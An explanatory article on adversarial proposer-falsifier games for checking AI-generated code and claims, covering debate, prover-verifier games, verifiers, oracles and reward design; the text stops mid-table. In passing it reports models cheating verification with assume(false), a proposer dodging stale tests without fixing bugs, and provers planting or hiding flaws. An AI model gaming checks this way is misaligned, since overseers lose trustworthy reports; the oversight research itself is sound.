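# Adversarial self-play between a proposer and a falsifier for checking AI-generated claims and code

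## How the game works: one model proposes, another tries to refute

Adversarial self-play between a proposer and a falsifier is a way of checking what an AI model produces by rewarding a second model for showing that it is wrong. The proposer writes something that can be right or wrong, such as a program, a proof or a biography. The falsifier looks for an error in it, or for something required that is missing. An adjudicator then decides whether the falsifier has found a real flaw. The adjudicator can be a run of the program, a proof checker, an encyclopedia, another model or a person. The game is adversarial because the falsifier gains when the proposer loses. It is self-play because the two are often copies of one model, which improve in training by playing each other, much as Go programs do.

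Using a critic to pick out likely errors reduces the amount of checking needed. A long program has to meet more requirements than anybody can write down, let alone test, such as handling empty inputs, odd characters and the 29th of February. *RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, describes a training method in which a critic names one requirement that the output probably fails, and a validator checks only that one. For a biography of Michael Jackson, the critic picks a single doubtful fact and the validator looks it up. The critic scores 1 if the fact is wrong, the writer scores 1 if it is right, and the other model scores 0. On eight-sentence biographies, the larger of two models trained this way needed 76,800 validator calls. A method that checked every fact needed 438,949, and its biographies were slightly less accurate.

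### One round, start to finish

Suppose the proposer has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, work through a faulty version, which in simplified notation looks like this:

```
largest(a):            # a holds n numbers, a[1] to a[n], with n at least 1
    result = a[1]
    i = 2
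    while i < n:
        if a[i] > result: result = a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return result
```

The proposer claims that for every non-empty list, the result is one of the numbers in the list and no number in the list exceeds it.

The function passes many tests. It returns 3 for [3, 1, 2], and it handles one-element lists correctly. It fails only when the last number is larger than all the others, because the loop stops one step before reaching it. In a list of 100 different numbers in random order, the last number is the largest one time in a hundred, so a handful of random tests will probably miss the bug. A falsifier that reads the loop condition can spot the error and submit the list [0, 1] as a counterexample.

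That submission is an attack, and the adjudicator settles it by running the function. The result starts at 0, `i` starts at 2, and `n` is 2, so the condition `i < n` is false and the loop never runs. The function returns 0, although the list contains a 1. The adjudicator upholds the attack, which makes it a refutation. The proposer repairs the function by changing `i < n` to `i <= n`, and the same list now gives 1. The list goes into an attack archive, a store of past refutations that every later version must handle correctly, and the falsifier then attacks the repaired function.

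In Huang and colleagues' own version, the attacker is an automatic prover rather than a language model. Its initial counterexample was a list of 11,800 numbers ending in 0 and 5. The list [0, 1] is an equally good refutation and much more useful to whoever has to fix the bug, so their tool shrinks counterexamples before showing them to anyone.

A person can also act as the judge. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a workflow for economic theory in which Claude Opus 4.8 proposes results, OpenAI's Codex attacks them, and the human author checks the algebra behind each finding before accepting or rejecting it. In one case, Claude claimed that a mechanism was neutral in its incentives in every realised outcome. Codex produced a counterexample on a network of two nodes linked to two others, and the author weakened the claim to neutrality on average.

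The falsifier's counterexamples need to be checked, because a model that learns only to produce counterexamples will offer them for true statements too. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tested this on undergraduate mathematics. Deleting one hypothesis from a theorem often makes it false, which gives a large supply of statements to refute. After a model was trained by imitation on these false statements alone, its first-try success rate on true theorems fell from 0.27 to 0.00 when the prompts matched its training. It had learned the form of a counterexample but not the requirement that the conclusion fail. The collapse occurred in all four training runs and in a second family of models.

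### What one counterexample proves

The claim about `largest` has the form "for every input x, the requirement holds", or ∀x P(x). Its negation is "there is an input x for which the requirement fails", or ∃x ¬P(x). So the falsifier can refute the claim with one such x, even if the program is right on every other input. Huang and colleagues write that a failed test is "actually a proof" that the program is incorrect.

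Passing tests doesn't prove that code is correct. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked, testing can reveal bugs but never establish that there are none. Even after a thousand failed attacks on the repaired function, the next one could succeed. The exception, which the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* credits to Dijkstra himself, is a function with finitely many possible inputs, because you can try them all.

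*RLAC* expresses the same asymmetry as a formula. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to task s meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is correct only if the minimum of R over all requirements c is 1, so one unmet requirement makes it incorrect. The falsifier tries to find such a requirement without checking the whole list. The economist's claim of "neutral in every outcome" failed in the same way, because it covered all cases and one counterexample was enough to refute it. Refuting "neutral on average" takes a calculation over all the outcomes, since a single bad case doesn't disprove an average.

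When a falsifier fails to break a function, that is evidence the function is correct, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often the falsifier finds real faults. Suppose 30% of a proposer's functions are faulty, and the adjudicator never upholds an attack on a good one. If the falsifier breaks 90% of the faulty functions, only about 4% of the survivors are faulty. If it breaks only 20% of them, about 26% of the survivors are faulty, which is little better than the original 30%.

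### Soundness and completeness

By the standard definitions in Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness*, a check is sound if it rejects every violation and complete if it accepts everything acceptable. Here the check is the falsifier and the adjudicator together, and an output passes if no attack on it succeeds. The check is sound if it refutes every flawed output, and complete if it passes every correct one. A check can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. But for most interesting properties of programs, Rice's theorem rules out an automatic check that is both.

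Completeness is easy to achieve when the adjudicator runs the program and checks the result against a correct statement of what the program should do. A correct function has no failing input, so the run will reject every error the falsifier reports in it. Soundness is harder because it depends on the falsifier's recall, the share of real errors that it finds. If a person or a model adjudicates instead, completeness becomes doubtful too, because a persuasive false alarm (an error reported in a correct output) may be accepted.

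Meyer also points out that soundness and completeness swap places if you reverse the goal. If the goal is to certify programs as *broken*, the game is sound, because running the program ensures that it never certifies a working one. But it is incomplete, because it misses some broken ones. Readers therefore need to know which goal a writer has in mind when the writer calls a falsifier "sound".

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, add something that matters once the proposer is a trained model. Their verifier hears an argument from a prover and accepts or rejects a claim. It is complete if *some* prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if *no* prover can trick it into accepting a false one. So soundness has to hold against a prover optimised to deceive, which is a far stronger demand than catching the mistakes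 that models happen to make. (They call this perfect precision, because they count accepted claims. Counted by errors, it is perfect recall.)

### Finding a flaw and checking one

This doesn't settle how hard it is to find the counterexample. Checking work is not always easier than doing it, though people often assume so, an intuition borrowed from the P versus NP problem in computer science. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts. It is also harder to establish that someone else's software is secure than to write secure software.

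Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts the point about security but applies the intuition to claims about the code instead of the code itself. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a piece of code has a security problem, but once somebody has pointed to a real problem, it is usually quite easy to confirm. He attributes the difficulty of the search to what he calls the position of the interior, meaning that someone looking for a flaw has to cover all of the code, while the person hiding it can concentrate on one place.

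The proposer starts with an advantage because it can hide a flaw, while the falsifier has to search for it. (Security writers call the hider the attacker, but here the falsifier makes the attacks.) The advantage shifts once the falsifier finds a flaw, because one is enough and the adjudicator can confirm it with little work. The balance depends a good deal on whether the proposer plants flaws or only makes mistakes. A proposer that plants a flaw can choose where to put it, but one that makes mistakes has no such control and could be caught on any input.

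Christiano's critics object that reviewing and auditing are easy only because nobody expects reviewers and auditors to catch everything. He agrees about fraud, but replies that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching it. That seems right for training, where a proposer that loses often enough will learn to stop cheating. It is less reassuring if you want to know whether one particular program that runs something important is safe.

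They also object that flaws that are hard to verify would be hard to notice, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano responds by looking at cases where the truth will come out anyway. For example, someone who claims a system is vulnerable can prove it by breaking in. He also looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had shown it to them.

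This is a good answer for code, but the evidence for prose is mixed. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) found in experiments that people evaluated work more effectively by judging critiques of critiques than by judging the work directly. But in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

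### Similar games with different rules

In cooperative review, one model also looks for errors in another's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) presents CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques to help people reviewing code reach better judgements. It caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did, and people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone. No opponent scores when a bug gets past this kind of review. In the falsification game the proposer does score, so it is rewarded for writing things that are hard to attack, whether or not they are correct.

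A falsifier only has to refute the proposer's answer, whereas in symmetric debate each model also defends an answer of its own. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks, and a human judge picks the winner. Because the judge is comparing two answers, the winner may just be the less bad one. A falsifier can refute a proof without having a better one, in which case the proposal fails and nothing replaces it.

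Debate seems to help weak judges. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which judges who had not seen the source text picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 54% without one. Having an opponent seems to matter. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. On 100 school mathematics problems, consultancy rewarded truthful argument less than a setup in which the judge took no advice.

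In the self-play literature, "proposer" can also mean a model that sets problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model invents coding tasks and then solves them. The task-setter earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved once in four tries earns 0.75. The aim is to produce useful exercises, not to test a claim. If anything, this proposer resembles a falsifier, since it earns more when the solver struggles. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name Proposer, for a model that edits the evidence in a case so that a solver has to reconsider it.

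### Where the game comes from

The game developed from debate, prover-verifier games and trained critiques, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, still treat as separate families of methods for overseeing AI. Debate is the oldest of them. Irving and colleagues based it on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiment can show where the claim holds. In their two-move version, which is already the falsification game, one agent offers an answer x to a question q, the other replies with y, and a judge H decides whether x still stands. The first agent can win if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, that is, if some x survives every possible reply. They also argued for self-play because a proposer much stronger than its opponent could lie in ways the opponent cannot refute, and using the same network for both sides keeps them matched.

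Anil and colleagues trained neural networks to play two roles from complexity theory, a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak but trusted verifier. In one task, the prover tries to convince the verifier that an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that location and reject the claim if it found no plus there. The verifier acts as both falsifier and adjudicator.

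Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also tried a simple form of the two-move game, in which a model generated several critiques of an answer and the one a model rated strongest determined the answer's score. On pairs of honest and misleading answers, this method identified the honest one less reliably than a model trained to say directly whether an answer had flaws, even when it generated more critiques. They did not use reinforcement learning, and summaries have no objective standard of correctness, so the result is weak evidence about code that can be checked by running tests. But it suggests that when nobody can reliably tell a good critique from a bad one, adding a critic may work less well than asking a model to grade the answer directly.

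## Deciding what counts as a valid refutation

When the falsifier submits an attack, an adjudicator decides whether it is valid, and both models learn from these decisions. If the adjudicator upholds false alarms, the proposer loses points for correct work, and if it rejects reports of real errors, the falsifier learns to stop reporting them. The strongest adjudicators use almost no judgement, but they need the most preparation, because someone has to specify exactly what counts as a correct output before a machine can check one.

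### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. The falsifier can attack a mathematical claim with a formal proof that it is false, such as a counterexample and a proof that it is one. If the checker accepts the proof, the claim as formally stated is false. Running the checker takes little compute, but writing the proof can take a lot of work.

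For programs, the proposer usually supplies the proof. It writes a function to meet a specification, which lists conditions on the inputs and the result. A verifier such as Dafny or Verus then tries to prove that every allowed input gives an allowed result, which passing tests almost never shows.

A rejection by Verus proves much less than an acceptance, because Verus is sound but incomplete. A correct program can fail verification because its author left out a hint that the verifier needed, such as a loop invariant (a condition that holds on every pass through a loop). So a failed verification doesn't refute the program, and the falsifier still has to find an input on which the program goes wrong.

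Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a training loop around the verifier's decisions. One model, which they call the "proposer" in the task-setting sense, writes specifications, and a solver writes programs to satisfy them. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification, and the researchers retrain it on the programs that Verus accepts. A specification counts as easy if at least 80% of attempts pass and hard if fewer than 20% do. The specification writer is given twelve examples labelled by difficulty and writes new specifications of a requested difficulty. The loop has no falsifier because the verifier already covers every input.

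The solver was a small open model with 3 billion parameters. On 78 problems from the programming benchmark MBPP, its first-try success rate was 36.78%, which is 9.6 times the 3.83% rate of the same model trained without any new specifications. This is the largest gain in the paper, but training began with the specifications of the test problems, though not with human solutions to them. When training began with a different set of problems, the solver scored 25.25% against 10.99%, a gain of 2.3 times. The smaller gain is a better guide to how the method would do on new problems.

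The verifier, Verus, mattered far more than the choice of problems. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its programs, including those Verus rejected, first-try success roughly halved on all three benchmarks. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the scores by 5.6% on average, and showing the specification writer the same examples every time lowered them by 10.6%. Verus also saved computation by filtering out malformed specifications, which made up more than half of those the model wrote. The main experiment took about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. Because Verus rejects some correct programs, the researchers avoided training methods that would penalize the solver for a rejection.

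### The specification gap

A proof checker can't tell whether the specification asks for the right thing. To illustrate formal verification, Wilf and colleagues use a sorting function whose specification requires only that the result be in order. This function meets it:

```
sort(a):
    # required: no element of the result is larger than the next one
    return []
```

If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the result be in order, a verifier can correctly accept a function that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no elements out of order. *Loop invariants* (2012) gives the full specification, in which the result must be sorted and also be a permutation of the input, with each element occurring as many times as before. If the specification instead compared the two lists as sets, which ignore repeats, a function could turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and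 still pass.

Adding the missing condition makes the proof harder. When *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017) adds it for a bubble sort, the loop invariants and the helper method need it too.

Gaps like this are common in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, had language models write verified code for thousands of formal specifications and inspected a sample of the successes by hand. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals, so about a quarter of the verified programs may not have solved the intended problem. The researchers also had to screen for cheating, such as inserting `assume(false)`, which lets the verifier prove anything.

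Models can make errors when they write the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the problem descriptions and code for 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong, and asked for specifications. A wrong program should fail a check against a faithful specification, but some passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the bug or because the model had copied the bug into it as intended behavior. More elaborate prompting did not fully fix this. The formal specifications were also worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about the code in ordinary language. A proof checker that uses a model's specification may therefore be a less reliable way to judge a program than a model that simply reads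 the code.

One remedy is to let the falsifier attack the specification too. It would submit a program that satisfies every stated condition but is plainly useless, like the `sort` above, and a person could confirm in seconds that it is useless.

### Comparing with a reference program

Sometimes there is no written specification, but there is a trusted program, perhaps an older or slower version. The attack is then an input. The adjudicator runs the proposed program and the trusted one on it, and upholds the attack if the outputs differ. For example, if the trusted program is the language's built-in sort, the input [2, 1] refutes `return []`.

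Comparing the program's output with a reference's takes two runs, plus the work of getting a trustworthy reference. The verdict is right if the input is allowed, the reference handles it correctly and only one output is acceptable. A route planner may not meet the last condition, because it can find a different route of the same length, so the adjudicator should compare lengths instead of routes.

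If you have no trusted program to check against, you can compare several untrusted ones. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes a method that finds the program variants whose outputs differ from that of the program under test, then takes their most common output as the expected one. This fails if the variants share a mistake.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the correct result for a test. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) describes the oracle problem as determining the correct expected outcome. Without a trusted oracle, a failed test shows only that the program's output differs from the expected result, and the expected result may be wrong.

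This happened to an AI agent that Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used to look for bugs in Python libraries. One library, python-dateutil, has a function that returns the date of Easter. Since Easter always falls on a Sunday, the agent wrote a test that comes down to this:

```
d = easter(2480, method=1)    # returns 19 April 2480
assert d.weekday() == 6       # 6 is Sunday, but the value is 4, Friday
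```

The test failed, and the agent reported a bug. But `method=1` returns the date in the old Julian calendar, while `weekday` assumes the modern Gregorian one. In 2480 the two calendars are 16 days apart, so 19 April in the Julian calendar is 5 May in the Gregorian, which is a Sunday. The library's maintainers replied that the function worked as intended but agreed that it was confusing.

When models write faulty tests, the error is usually in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, and people then examined the incorrect tests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 89% of the errors were in the expected output and 11% were in the input. A falsifier like this one could choose inputs well and still often be wrong about what the program should return.

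Showing the model the code can make its tests worse, because the model may assume that the program's current behaviour is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which writing tests from faulty code cut fault detection from 25% to about 14%. When Ma gave models the business requirements but no source code, their expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program's actual behaviour. These results suggest that a falsifier should work out expected outputs from the task description alone, even if it reads the code to choose its inputs.

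### Testing a stated property

You can often state something about the right output without knowing the output itself. For example, decoding an encoded message should give back the original. In property-based testing, somebody states such a property and the kind of input it applies to, and a library generates inputs until one violates the property or the library reaches a set limit. A failing input shows that the program lacks the property, which is an error only if the program was supposed to have it.

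Weak properties, like weak specifications, let errors through. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a companion article by Maaz and colleagues, describes a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order, so `return []` would pass. Models often write even weaker checks. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list's length is at least zero, which is true of every list. When asked to add assertions to correct programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for completeness, which reflects how well the assertions reject buggy variants.

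Maaz and colleagues built an agent that acts as a falsifier against programs already in wide use. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, reads a library's code and documentation and proposes properties that the documentation supports. It then writes and runs tests for those properties, and reconsiders each failure before reporting a bug. It produced 984 bug reports across 100 Python packages.

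Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of these reports. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the valid share runs from 42% to 70%. The sample also excluded the fifth of reports that a model had scored lowest, so the valid share among all 984 may be lower. Ranking the reports helped a lot, since 18 of the 21 that a model gave full marks were valid.

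Some of the bugs were in important software. The agent found that a function in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, sometimes returned negative samples from the Wald distribution, which has only positive values. In another library, a function for splitting a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent caught this by testing that the chunks, put back together, gave the original dictionary.

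The agent cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug. In a later round, three paid experts reviewed the most serious candidates, taking an average of an hour per bug, and the researchers discarded any candidate that one of the experts was unsure about. Checking a report this way probably costs more than producing it.

### Crashes and time-outs

A crash can refute a program even when the correct output is unknown. *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) uses this to train one language model as both proposer and falsifier. For each programming problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs with no expected outputs, and the system runs every program on every input. An input counts as a good attack if some programs crash or time out on it while others finish normally. If every program finishes, the input has revealed no faults. If every program fails, the system discards the input because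 it probably breaks the rules of the problem. In a sample of these attacks, about 30% used boundary or extreme values, such as an empty input, and 24% used unusual but valid formatting.

This misses any program that finishes normally with the wrong answer. The faulty `largest` function from the previous section returns 0 for [0, 1] without crashing, so the attack would fail. Throwing away inputs that break all 16 programs also loses any real bug they share. Wrapping a program's code in `try/except` can also hide a crash, because it catches the error and lets the program carry on. Huang, Yu and Wei acknowledge this last risk.

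Perhaps for these reasons, they don't rely on crashes alone. To enter the training data, a program has to pass at least 80% of the ordinary tests with known outputs and finish normally on at least 30% of the attacks. The loop therefore needs ground-truth tests, though it needs no "ground-truth code", as the abstract says.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, first-try success rose from 41.7% to 46.7% on held-out contest problems and from 25.6% to 35.8% on MBPP. A 7-billion-parameter version had slightly lower first-try success on MBPP than ReasonFlux-Coder, a rival trained using tests with expected outputs (28.8% against 29.5%). In a separate comparison on contest problems, replacing the trained attacks with random ones lowered first-try success from 34.8% to 30.7%, so choosing inputs to cause failures helps even with such a crude signal.

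### Looking a claim up

Factual prose can't be run like code, but the falsifier can submit a disputed sentence together with a passage that contradicts it. *RLAC* checks biographies in much the same way: the critic picks a fact and the validator looks it up. If a biography and an encyclopedia give different years of birth, the adjudicator upholds the attack, and the verdict is as reliable as the encyclopedia.

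A refutation is harder to judge when the source doesn't mention the claim. If the encyclopedia doesn't mention an award, the proposer may have invented the award or the article may be incomplete, so the rules should specify in advance who wins in that case. A judge, usually a model, also has to decide whether the passage contradicts the sentence, and it can misread either one. Looking up one sentence takes little effort if a suitable source exists.

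### Model judges

Most long mathematical arguments have neither a formal version nor a reference to compare them with, but their errors are often local. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call a subject witness-admitting if a judge can confirm an error in a wrong answer from a short excerpt. The witness might be a counterexample to a lemma or a false step in the algebra.

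Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, uses such witnesses to rank models without an answer key. An adjudicator with a limited budget of effort B rules on a witness w against answer a to question q. The ruling, written Check(w; q, a, B), is "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". An answer stands if no critic in a chosen set produces a witness that the adjudicator upholds. Correctness is therefore relative to those critics, and a stronger critic may later refute an answer that stands today.

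Under the rules, a critic wins by identifying an error, or by showing that the answer leaves out so much that nobody could check it within the budget. If the answer is wrong but not in the way the critic claimed, the attack fails. An attack that makes several claims succeeds if one of them correctly identifies a material error. This could encourage critics to pad their attacks with guesses, so an attack with too many claims can be rejected. If the critic shows that the question is ill-posed, neither side scores.

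In the experiment, eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 each wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics. The other models answered them, and the model that wrote the question either accepted each answer or attacked it. After a short debate, a panel of the models not involved in the dispute voted. Unanimous verdicts stood, and people judged the rest. The panel upheld 566 attacks, rejected 10 and referred 44 to people.

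One dispute shows how a model judge can go wrong. The critic pointed out that an answer had confused two measures of an operator's size, and the defender admitted it. Five judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 ruled for the defender because the defender had acknowledged the mistake. Requiring unanimity sends a case like this to a person, but it can't help when all the judges make the same error.

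Marro and colleagues also let each model replace the human adjudicators, and the ranking of the eight models hardly changed. They conclude that weak models can adjudicate reliably. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a judge that upheld every attack would have matched 566 of the panel's 576 unanimous verdicts. The panel unanimously rejected only ten attacks, too few to show much about whether a weak judge would recognise an invalid one.

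The researchers also looked for errors the critics had missed, by comparing answers to the same question that had both survived. A stronger model judged 4.23% of 3,779 such pairs to be incompatible, which means at least one answer in each was wrong. For pairs of the four strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. These are lower bounds on the errors missed, since two wrong answers can agree.

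### A person judging one narrow dispute

The people in this experiment judged individual claims rather than whole solutions. They saw the claim, its witness and the debate, and they could use any tool, including a language model. All of them had a master's degree or a doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They ruled on 186 claims, including those from preliminary runs. The work took about 90 hours, or about half an hour per claim if that total includes the preliminary runs.

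The falsifier should be required to submit a concrete case, because even a narrow question about an assertion can be hard to answer by reading it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) discusses a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model's assertion for this function used the condition `i != j`, which looks reasonable but skipped pairs with equal values, when it should only have avoided comparing an entry with itself. For the list [1, 1] and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is "true", because the two entries are 0 apart, but the assertion expects "false". A person can judge the dispute much more easily from the list, the threshold and the disputed answer than from the assertion.

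People also disagree about what a program is meant to do. When the two researchers scored the Python bug reports independently, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best judge of such disputes is whoever decides how the program should behave, as the maintainers did for the Easter function.

### The strongest adjudicator for each type of output

| Type of output | Strongest available adjudicator | Main remaining risk |
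|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a formal statement | Proof checker, given a proof or a disproof | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Program with a full formal specification | Verifier to certify it; a run on a failing input to refute it | The specification omits a requirement |
| Program with a trusted older or slower version | Run of both programs on the same input | The reference is wrong, or several outputs are correct |
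| Program with documentation but no reference | Stated property tested on generated inputs, with review of failures | Nobody promised the property, or it is too weak |
| Program with only a description of valid inputs | Crash or time-out | The program finishes normally with a wrong answer |
| Factual prose | Lookup in a trusted source | The source is wrong or doesn't cover the claim |
| Informal proof or long technical argument | Panel of models, with a person deciding split votes | All the judges accept the same bad argument |
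| Behaviour that may or may not be intended | The person responsible for the program | Slow, and that person may be unavailable |

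## Setting the rewards and training both models

In *RLAC*, the winner of each attack earns 1 and the loser earns 0. The paper derives this rule from a definition of a correct answer and tests it on biographies and code.

### From a list of requirements to a game

The aim is a proposer whose answers meet every requirement as often as possible. R(s, a, c) is 1 for a requirement that the answer meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, so multiplying all the values of R together gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for any other. The chance of a fully correct answer is therefore the average of that product:

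```
chance of a fully correct answer
  = average over answers a of [ product of R(s, a, c) over all c ]
  = average over answers a of [ minimum of R(s, a, c) over all c ]
```

The two lines are equal because every R is either 0 or 1, and a single 0 makes both the product and the minimum 0. The falsifier stands in for the minimum: it reads the task and the answer and picks one requirement c. Training pushes the falsifier to make R small and the proposer to make it large:

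```
max over proposers, min over falsifiers, of the average of R(s, a, c)
```

This game has the same solution as the original problem if the falsifier can find an unmet requirement whenever there is one. A real falsifier sometimes misses one, and every miss raises the proposer's score. Suppose an answer meets 19 of 20 requirements and the falsifier picks one to challenge at random. The average R is then 0.95, although the answer is wrong and the minimum is 0. If the adjudicator is accurate, the proposer's average score is therefore at least as high as its rate of fully correct answers.

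### One round of training

A round goes like this:

1. The proposer writes several answers to each task: ten per biography in the experiments, and eight per programming problem.
2. The falsifier makes one attack on each answer, and the adjudicator rules on it. Answers that survive count as good and the others as bad.
3. The falsifier makes several attacks on the same answer, four for a biography and two for a program. Upheld attacks count as good and rejected ones as bad.
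4. An update makes each model more likely to produce its good outputs and less likely to produce its bad ones.

The update uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs. For a good answer a⁺ and a bad answer a⁻ to the same task, the loss is

```
−log σ( β · [ log( p(a⁺) / p_ref(a⁺) ) − log( p(a⁻) / p_ref(a⁻) ) ] )
```

Here p is the probability the model gives an answer, p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the good answer's probability relative to the bad one's. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. If all ten answers to a task survive, or all ten fail, there are no pairs, so the proposer learns nothing from that task.

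The falsifier's instructions don't allow it to say that an answer is correct. For a biography, it has to give the number of one sentence and state the wrong claim in at most eight words. The adjudicator first checks that the sentence makes this claim, because the falsifier could otherwise win by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the proposer. It looks the claim up in Wikipedia only after this check.

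For code, the falsifier submits only an input, and the adjudicator gets the expected output from a reference program. The dataset had no reference programs, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write some and kept those that did best on the dataset's tests (99.7% accuracy). They also used this model as a starting point for training, so the reference programs could share some of the proposer's mistakes.

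### Results on biographies

The researchers trained the models on biographies of 120 people and tested them on 50 others. They measured FactScore, the share of a biography's factual claims that Wikipedia supports. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.653 on eight-sentence biographies before training. It scored 0.723 after training on a fixed reward model's scores, 0.867 after training with every fact checked, and 0.889 after training with the game.

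The game used 5.7 times fewer adjudicator calls than exhaustive checking for these biographies. For four-sentence ones, it used 4.4 times fewer, and the scores were closer, at 0.796 against 0.786. A longer biography contains more facts to check, but an attack still needs only one check. The reduction in calls is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, which is small for a test on 50 people. FactScore also doesn't account for missing facts, and the game's biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts than those from exhaustive checking.

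The score fell from 0.653 to 0.641 early in training because the falsifier could not yet pick out the obvious errors and often attacked minor or correct claims. The adjudicator matters even more. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.607 after training, down from 0.619 before.

The falsifier has to keep learning too. The proposer's answers soon survived about 81% of attacks from a frozen falsifier, compared with about 60% by round 16 when the falsifier was still training.

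### Results on code

For code, the researchers trained on 2,000 problems, 9% of the roughly 22,000 used by AceCoder-Rule, a method that runs a fixed set of tests on every program. They averaged the results over several benchmarks:

| Starting model | Untrained | AceCoder-Rule | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 50.8 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

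The gains over AceCoder-Rule are less than one point, but the game ran far fewer tests during training, 192,000 compared with about 7.86 million. Much of that reduction comes from using fewer problems. Per problem, the game ran a little over a quarter as many tests as AceCoder-Rule.

The share of the falsifier's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds when the falsifier was frozen, but stayed above 39% when it was trained. The frozen falsifier's tests had become small variations on earlier ones, and the proposer learned to avoid them without fixing its bugs. The effect of training the falsifier on final performance is less certain. First-try success on HumanEval was 92.1% with the frozen falsifier and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of only two of the benchmark's 164 problems.

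The method works less well when there is no objective way to judge whether an attack is valid. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tried it on four tests of social understanding in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, without ground-truth labels for the rewards. It beat the untrained model by 1.50 points on judging intentions, 2.29 on sentiment and 10.55 on respecting a user's preferences, but did 1.15 points worse on recognising humour. Their own method, which determines which of two answers the evidence favours, gained more on all four.

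### When the falsifier should stay silent

A falsifier that must always attack will raise a false alarm about every correct output. This wastes little if a program decides whether an attack is valid, but a person who has to review the reports will soon stop reading them. Letting the falsifier stay silent and penalising it for rejected attacks solves this problem.

Suppose an upheld attack earns 1, a rejected one costs c, and silence earns 0. If the falsifier's chance of being right is p, attacking earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when

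```
p > c / (1 + c)
```

If a falsifier assigns a 60% probability to an error, its expected reward for attacking is therefore 0.5 when c is 0.25 and 0.2 when c is 1. When c is 3, the expected reward is -0.6, so the falsifier should stay silent.

| Penalty c | Attack if the chance of being right exceeds | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | Cheap automatic checks, where a missed error is expensive |
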